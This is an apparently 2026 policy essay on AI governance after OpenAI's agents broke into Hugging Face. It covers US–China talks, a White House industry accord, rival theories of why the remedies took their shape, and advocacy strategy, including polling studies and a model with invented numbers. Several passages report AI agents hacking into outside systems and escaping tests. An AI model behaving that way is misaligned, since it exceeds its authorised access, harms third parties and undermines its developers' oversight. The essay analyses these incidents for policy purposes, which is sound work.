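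Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails", but this is doubtful. According to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Xi was still calling for more coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control, which would be odd if they had just settled these issues. The White House had not yet published its own account when HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* appeared.

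Three days before that meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Beijing threatened countermeasures. Trump had put off tougher limits, saying "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there." Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship could support.

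### Old proposals and new measures

Most of the proposals predate the crisis. Gizmodo's *OpenAI joins Anthropic in call for international AI watchdog* recalls the 2023 open letter, signed by Musk and Yoshua Bengio, that asked for a six-month pause on the most advanced models. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the research group GovAI, proposed that developers pause together when tests find dangerous abilities in a model. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93 per cent of whom thought that laboratories should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous abilities. On 4 June 2026, six weeks before Hugging Face's first disclosure, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. That month Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also argued for compulsory testing and auditing of frontier models, like that required for aircraft.

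| Proposal | Earlier version | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated slowdown | Open letter and GovAI scheme, 2023; Anthropic, June 2026 | Not adopted; companies paused some of their own work |
| Compulsory tests and audits | Amodei, June 2026 | Voluntary audits under the accord |
| US–China talks on AI risks | Geneva, May 2024 | Resumed under a new name |
| US–China incident channel | Talks before the September summit | Agreed, without public details |
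| Independent investigation of incidents | METR, July 2026 | One, on terms that OpenAI set |

The Geneva meeting shows that the two governments could discuss AI risks without a break-in to prompt them. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported that they exchanged views there on technological risks and global governance, and that China complained about American restrictions on its AI industry, a complaint it could also have made in Shenzhen.

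### Did the diagnosis choose the remedy?

Competition was the explanation with the most striking support, since rival companies and more than 1,200 of their employees endorsed it. A constructivist would expect this explanation to have shaped the remedy, but it has produced no limit on anyone's pace of development. Leaders of three of the six companies in the accord said publicly in September that development needed pacing, but the document they signed two weeks later does not address pacing.

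A constructivist can answer that another explanation of the break-ins prevailed. The accord's controls and its clause on hacking fit OpenAI's diagnosis of poor safeguards and misaligned agents, and the incident channel fits Bessent's concern about out-of-control agents. It is hard to see why anyone would have written a clause about models hacking into systems without the events of the summer. The outside auditors are also a real change, since the final version of SB 53 did not include them.

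The materialist explanation of why that diagnosis won is simpler. Trump had opposed new rules that might slow development, and the companies had already announced tighter controls and, in two cases, outside evaluators. The accord added little to these measures. Slowing development would also have threatened the AI boom, on which about 40 per cent of the stock market depends, by Axios' figures. That dependence gives the companies a good deal of structural power.

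But the companies didn't simply get what they wanted. In the two months before the letter, the administration had used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks, and had made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its own. It could probably have imposed compulsory audits too. If the leading companies meant what they said in July, they asked Washington for help with pacing and didn't get it. Some critics suspect they wanted rules that would shut out smaller rivals, but the accord contains no such rules.

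A rationalist would start with the prisoner's dilemma that Axios describes. Suppose each laboratory would rather race whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Persuasion can't help them, and only an outside enforcer can. That explains why they turned to the government and why a voluntary accord leaves out the pace of development. It also explains why an incident channel exists alongside chip controls, since both governments gain from an early warning but neither wants to give up an advantage.

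Constructivists can reasonably reply that whether the laboratories face this dilemma depends on what they believe about the danger. A director who thinks an unchecked race could end in disaster for everyone may prefer to slow down if her rivals do too, and then she needs only assurance that they will. An idea would have changed the game she is playing. Amodei's pledge and Altman's quick promise to match it look a little like this, although letting in evaluators is a much smaller concession than slowing down.

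It is also unclear how far the signatories were in Blyth's state of uncertainty. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote that he didn't know "whether or when" a slowdown might be necessary but wanted a plan for one. People may well ask for such an option because they can't tell what will serve them, or because they have calculated carefully and found that it has little downside.

The crisis has changed what governments and companies say, and has led to some modest new arrangements. Interests seem to have set the limits of these arrangements, which cover what Trump, Xi and the companies could all accept in September. Nobody has yet given up anything valuable, as the Soviet Union did in its concessions of 1987–90.

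### What to look for in 2027

Almost everything known about these decisions comes from people defending them. No public record shows what Altman told the White House about pacing, who drafted the accord, or whether anyone proposed a clause on pace that was rejected. Records of the accord could show pressure from the government, as the Treasury's 2008 talking points did, or they could show that the companies wrote the draft themselves.

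Even the independent investigation had limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove non-public information. The investigators say they described any important redactions, but that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their decisions about the report. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for the terms and wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, with a law to require it if companies refused.

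Only a few months have passed, and Blyth's two transformations took years. The best evidence for the constructivists would be a decision to give up something valuable, made by people whose power and interests have not changed. Trump will still be president in 2027, so if he accepts compulsory incident reporting or a limit on automated AI research because he has come to see the danger differently, the materialists will have trouble explaining it. A new law would be weaker evidence, because control of Congress changed in the November elections. A company continuing its pause while a rival releases a better model would also support the constructivists, since the pauses so far can be explained by companies not wanting to be hacked by their own products.

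The materialists' case would be stronger if the auditors' reports stay private, if training restarts whenever a competitor gets ahead, or if a later law merely copies the accord. A working incident channel alongside ever tighter chip controls would support the rationalists. Another large break-in would make the evidence harder to interpret, because it would change beliefs and the companies' legal and commercial risks at the same time.

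Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A published list of the incidents each government must report would be a small result, but it would be the first part of the channel that outsiders could check.

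## Dividing effort between narratives and coalitions in AI strategy

Ten weeks passed between OpenAI's admission that its agents had attacked Hugging Face and the signing of the White House accord. Anyone who wanted the accord to include compulsory audits or a limit on pace had those ten weeks to explain the break-ins and find supporters, unless they had started earlier. Several writers on AI policy argue for starting earlier, but they differ over whether to put the effort into messages or allies.

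### Preparing the explanation

*The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a Substack essay by gabsherm, warns that a crisis opens a "narrative vacuum" that industry talking points or oversimplified press reports may fill. It says advocates should give officials clear definitions of the problem before a crisis, along with proposals short enough to anchor a negotiation. It also says safety researchers should be among the first people officials call, which depends more on relationships than on wording.

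Chatham House, a London think tank, makes a similar case for international agreements. Governments keep drafted treaties for years and bring them out when an emergency or scandal creates an opening. Its example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down HFCs, a family of refrigerant gases. An American-led draft was ready years before other governments agreed to it. The draft saved time once they were willing, but it evidently wasn't the reason they agreed.

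Others want to reach the public. The Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety, has published the most detailed plan. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that when voters care little about an issue, officials and lobbies settle it among themselves. They would raise public interest by talking about jobs, children and relationships, then steer it towards measures that also guard against catastrophes, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and liability. They cite environmental policy as a precedent, since worries about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into one agenda. Like Leicht (2025), they oppose building a public movement around AI safety alone. They admit that a campaign like theirs could stall at "shallow interventions" such as age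 limits on chatbots.

### Recruiting allies

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), the non-profit whose 2023 letter called for a six-month AI pause, has worked on both narratives and coalitions. In February 2026 it launched an advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, with up to $8 million to spend in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Cardinal & Pine (2026) put North Carolina's share at $1.2 million.

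In March the institute published a declaration negotiated in several workshops with unions, churches, conservative family groups and progressive organisations. The American Federation of Teachers supported it, as did the actors' union, which had also backed SB 1047. *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) lists 33 principles, including labels that identify bots and criminal liability for executives whose systems cause certain egregious harms. Steve Bannon and Ralph Nader endorsed the declaration. Ben Cumming, FLI's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that this was "the only issue" on which such people were "fighting for the same thing". Five days after the declaration, Governor Ron DeSantis told Florida's state agencies to work with the institute on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companion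 apps.

Child-safety and family groups have their own organisation, the Alliance for a Better Future, which expected to spend at least $10 million on federal and state campaigns in 2026, according to Fox News. *Big Tech in the Crosshairs of New Coalition With Lots to Spend* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that many child-safety advocates thought the White House's March framework did too little. Their opponents have more money. MediaPost's *Group Initiates $100M Ad Campaign Promoting Trump's AI Agenda* describes a campaign run by Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, and the super PACs spent tens of millions more.

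AI companies would be the most powerful allies but are the hardest to rely on. In a statement on the AI policy window, OpenAI promises to slow or stop work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard. A company that means this should welcome a law that requires the same of its rivals. But under the promise, OpenAI decides when a risk is unacceptable, and a good law would give that decision to someone else.

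### What a message can change

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly American and some British. Participants in the three treatment groups each read five headlines with a few lines of text, about either threats to humanity's survival, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups would differ in subject but not in tone.

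The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. That is the same average change as if one reader in four had moved up a single step. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, where the rise was 0.31 and too small to be reliable once the researchers had corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. (They had registered 69.)

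The main question was whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that are already happening, and it did not do so consistently. In the second experiment, extinction headlines lowered ratings of how serious present harms would be by 0.42 points out of ten, but the drop did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants thought throughout that present harms were more likely than catastrophes.

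This finding is useful to anyone building an alliance, because a union or a children's charity may fear that talk of extinction will push its own cause aside. Members of the public can apparently worry about both. However, the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the finding leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. Allies compete for all three, and committees have limited time for hearings.

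The participants also saw only one kind of story, and only once. In a real crisis they would hear several, some from the companies involved. Even people who believe that AI could cause a catastrophe may not support a particular law.

To get closer to measuring action, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages would make them most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages on six themes, and each person answered 15 questions by picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best. Messages about children also did well, and their scores varied least with wording. Extinction came last overall, and most groups ranked it last or second to last, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth of six.

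This method forces people to choose between messages, so it can rank them but doesn't show whether any would get people to sign a petition. The focus groups were also less encouraging about the winning theme, jobs. Participants cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the worry to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Longer contact seems to have larger effects, but the evidence is weaker. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed 89 people who attended an event at Harvard. Their median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from advanced AI rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Among self-described experts, nobody raised their estimates and 20 per cent lowered them. The attendees had chosen to be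 there, and their initial estimates were far higher than the general public's. In a pilot that Noah Wilson reported on LessWrong, participants spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks, and 79 per cent then said they were more concerned, though they could have guessed which answer the researcher hoped for.

The test most relevant to crisis planning took place during a crisis. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds of focus groups, in late July and mid-August, in which people turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. The July script cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to support its warnings about catastrophe, which worked fairly well on liberals but not on conservatives. In August the researchers replaced the three men with a plain account of the Hugging Face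 break-in and found "a sizable persuasive effect". Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

Engagious doesn't report how many people took part or who paid for the tests. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, such as by admitting that the risks sound like science fiction, so the incident may not fully explain the result. Still, the result fits Trippenbach and colleagues' view that people respond to examples they can picture. Extinction may have done badly in their 2025 test partly because nobody could yet point to a case.

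Engagious's more important finding for dividing effort is that participants in its July focus groups supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The measures it recommends include incident reporting, a "kill switch" and government testing of AI systems. If the finding holds outside focus groups, advocates of these measures don't need to convince the public that AI could end the world. Advocates of an international limit on the pace of development probably do, since it is hard to see why anyone would accept the sacrifice otherwise.

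Public opinion is also less one-sided than campaigners imply. The Institute for Family Studies, which supports the FLI declaration, reports that "a mere 32%" of American voters agree with Marc Andreessen that AI is quite possibly the best thing our civilisation has created and that we have a moral obligation to develop it. About as many, 31%, disagree.

### A model with invented numbers

A simple model makes the choice between messages and allies easier to discuss. The model is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

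Chance of adoption = chance that the accepted diagnosis fits the proposal × chance that a sufficient coalition backs it

Suppose the proposal is a law requiring companies to report AI incidents to a federal agency. The diagnosis fits if people conclude that companies missed or hid warnings, and doesn't fit if they conclude that one company configured one test badly. The coalition is sufficient if it includes the legislators and the president whose consent the law needs. (To multiply the two, the coalition figure has to be its chance of forming when the diagnosis does fit.)

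If the diagnosis has a 0.3 chance of fitting and the coalition has a 0.2 chance of forming, the law has a 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 chance of passing. Suppose a million dollars can add 0.1 to either probability. Spending it on the diagnosis raises the law's chance to 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, while spending it on the coalition raises it to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

The money is better spent on the coalition, the weaker factor, unless strengthening it costs more than one and a half times as much per point as improving the diagnosis. At the start, a fitting diagnosis fails four times out of five for lack of votes, while a coalition fails seven times out of ten for lack of a fitting diagnosis. Adding 0.1 to one factor raises their product by a tenth of the other, so raising the smaller factor gains more.

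It makes sense to spend everything on the weaker factor only until the two are equal. With $4 million, putting it all into the diagnosis gives 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and putting it all into the coalition gives 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. Splitting the money to bring both up to 0.45 gives about 0.20.

These results assume that work on one factor does not affect the other, which the two schools would dispute. The table shows the effect of spending the same million dollars under four assumptions.

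| Assumption | Before | Spent on diagnosis | Spent on coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both matter and neither affects the other | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Allies also spread the diagnosis, adding 0.05 to it | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.105 |
| Diagnosis has no effect (strict materialist view) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Diagnosis creates the coalition, adding 0.1 to it, and organising without one fails (Blyth's view) | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

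If allies spread the diagnosis, recruiting them is better than advertising even if it costs twice as much. A teachers' union that accepts a diagnosis of an AI incident can repeat it to its members, who are more likely to trust the union than an advertisement from an unfamiliar group. The strategist should spend nothing on messages according to the strict materialist view, and everything on them according to Blyth's.

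Which row applies probably depends on the proposal. Unions, parents and governors already know what they dislike about AI, and they opposed the 2025 moratorium for separate reasons, so they hardly needed a shared theory to act. A limit on the pace of AI research has few natural supporters, so somebody would have to persuade people that they had an interest in it, which is much closer to Blyth's case.

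### Years for allies, days for a diagnosis

The effort required also changes over time. A coalition is easy to build slowly but nearly impossible to build in a week. The organisations in FLI's declaration needed several meetings to agree on principles, and agreeing on a bill is much harder. The unions and churches among them had members and staff long before anyone asked them about AI. Waging Nonviolence (2025) notes that the climate movement took decades to build, and warns that it may be too late to act by the time AI's risks are fully visible.

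An explanation of an incident is easiest to establish in the first days, when officials and reporters are still asking what happened. Later, it has to displace an existing one, and outside lobbyists in Washington managed at most one partial reframing in 98 issues. This suggests spending most of the budget on allies in quiet years, while keeping a few people ready to publish a credible account within a day or two of an incident. When one happens, nearly everyone should work on the explanation for a week and then return to working with allies.

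But some of the explaining has to happen before a crisis. A company whose model misbehaves will be tempted to say that one system had a fault, which has now been fixed. People who have never heard why a developer might struggle to control its models will find this reasonable and have no reason to look further. A strategist who expects agents to escape from tests should say so publicly, and explain what an escape would mean, before it happens.

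The public may also settle on an explanation more slowly than officials do. In mid-August, most of Engagious's participants had not heard of a break-in that Hugging Face disclosed a month earlier. That leaves advocates more time than the usual advice about the first 72 hours suggests, although the people drafting the remedy may not wait for the public.

### When several governments must agree

An agreement between the United States and China needs a sufficient coalition in both countries. If the same invented figures as before apply to each government and the two are independent, the chance falls to 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036, or about one in 280. The real chance would be higher, since one incident can alarm both governments and each is more willing to sign if the other is. The arithmetic still shows how much harder it is to reach an agreement than to pass a law.

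Strengthening the coalition in one country raises the result to 0.09 × 0.06 = 0.0054. If one explanation could improve the diagnosis in both countries for the same money, the result would be 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064. A diagnosis that can be shared across borders is therefore worth more in international work than in domestic work. American advocates also have little choice, because they can't organise voters or lobby the Communist Party in China, but they can talk to Chinese scientists, as Western physicists talked to Soviet ones at the Pugwash conferences.

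Some explanations will not persuade people in other countries. The Chinese government could easily see the break-ins of 2026 as proof that American companies are careless, which would give it no reason to restrain Chinese ones. An explanation of how agents trained by anyone might behave would be more persuasive, especially if Chinese researchers had reproduced the result.

Agreement about the danger doesn't guarantee action. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that governments decide according to how bad they think losing control of AI would be, but adds that rising concern among researchers and the public doesn't necessarily change policy. Twenty-eight countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic risks from frontier AI, but by May 2024 the practical result was a planned network of AI safety institutes.

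A treaty would still need votes at home, from two-thirds of the US Senate, or 67 senators. The Democrats will have 56 seats when the newly elected Senate meets in January 2027, so even if all of them voted for a treaty, it would need 11 Republicans. Engagious's groups give a hint of where those votes might come from. Some of the conservative men in them feared that if America regulated itself, nothing would bind China, but most of those men supported a binding international agreement. The worry about China may therefore weaken the case for a domestic law while strengthening the case for a treaty. A president could avoid the Senate by signing an executive agreement, but the next president could abandon it.

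### Finding out what is missing

A strategist can't observe either probability, but she can ask the people whose consent she needs what would have to change for them to agree. Those who dispute the cause of the incident, or think a different remedy would deal with it, haven't accepted the diagnosis. If they accept the cause but then bring up an employer in their district, a donor or a colleague, they are describing a missing coalition. Gavin Newsom did this in his 2024 veto message, where he accepted the danger and then mentioned the state's AI companies. More speeches about catastrophe would probably not have changed his mind.

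Politicians don't always give their real reasons. A senator who wants data-centre jobs may say the evidence doesn't convince her, because that sounds better. Answering her objection is a way to test this. If she accepts the answer and changes her position, her reading of the evidence was the obstacle. If she raises a new objection each time, her doubts are probably not about the evidence.

There are also signs outside these conversations. If groups that would gain from a proposal ignore it, or reporters treat every incident as one company's blunder, the explanation is weak. If polls are favourable but no committee schedules a hearing, the votes are missing. In FLI's polling, 83 per cent of Americans agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, but this is at best a sign that the votes are missing, since agreeing with the statement commits them to nothing.

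The most useful exercise is probably to list the 60 senators a federal law would need and write down what each one wants. A strategist who can't complete the list needs allies who know what the senators want.

### How each choice goes wrong

A popular story can fail for lack of political backing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites a 2023 poll in which about 60 per cent of Americans supported the six-month pause FLI had asked for, but no government ordered one. A story can also persuade people and still lead them to the wrong remedy. Someone who becomes convinced that AI will be immensely powerful may want to slow it down, or may want her own country to get it first. Trump's remark about winning super intelligence is an example of the second response to a belief he shares with safety campaigners.

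Coalitions fail by making concessions, as the sponsors of the Californian and New York safety laws did to win over their governors. Supporters can reasonably say that a weak law is a start, and that an office that collects safety plans today could audit them later. Trippenbach and colleagues hope for the same kind of progress from measures that begin with chatbots, but they say it depends on advocates continuing to push after the first success.

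Opponents can also weaken a coalition by meeting one ally's demands at a time, and the FRONTIER Act's exemption for state protections for minors may have that effect. A parents' group that joined the fight to save those protections has much less reason to stay once they are safe, which leaves the people worried about catastrophe alone in opposing the rest of the Act's override of state law. If child safety brought most of the coalition together, the exemption could break it up.

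Advocates can reduce this risk by agreeing which clauses nobody may trade away, though such a promise is hard to enforce when an ally sees a deal it likes. Choosing measures that the allies can't get separately works better. A single duty to report AI incidents could cover both a chatbot that encourages a teenager to harm himself and an agent that breaks out of a test. The reporting form that Florida is developing with FLI covers only companion apps, and a parent who wanted it has no particular reason to ask for more.
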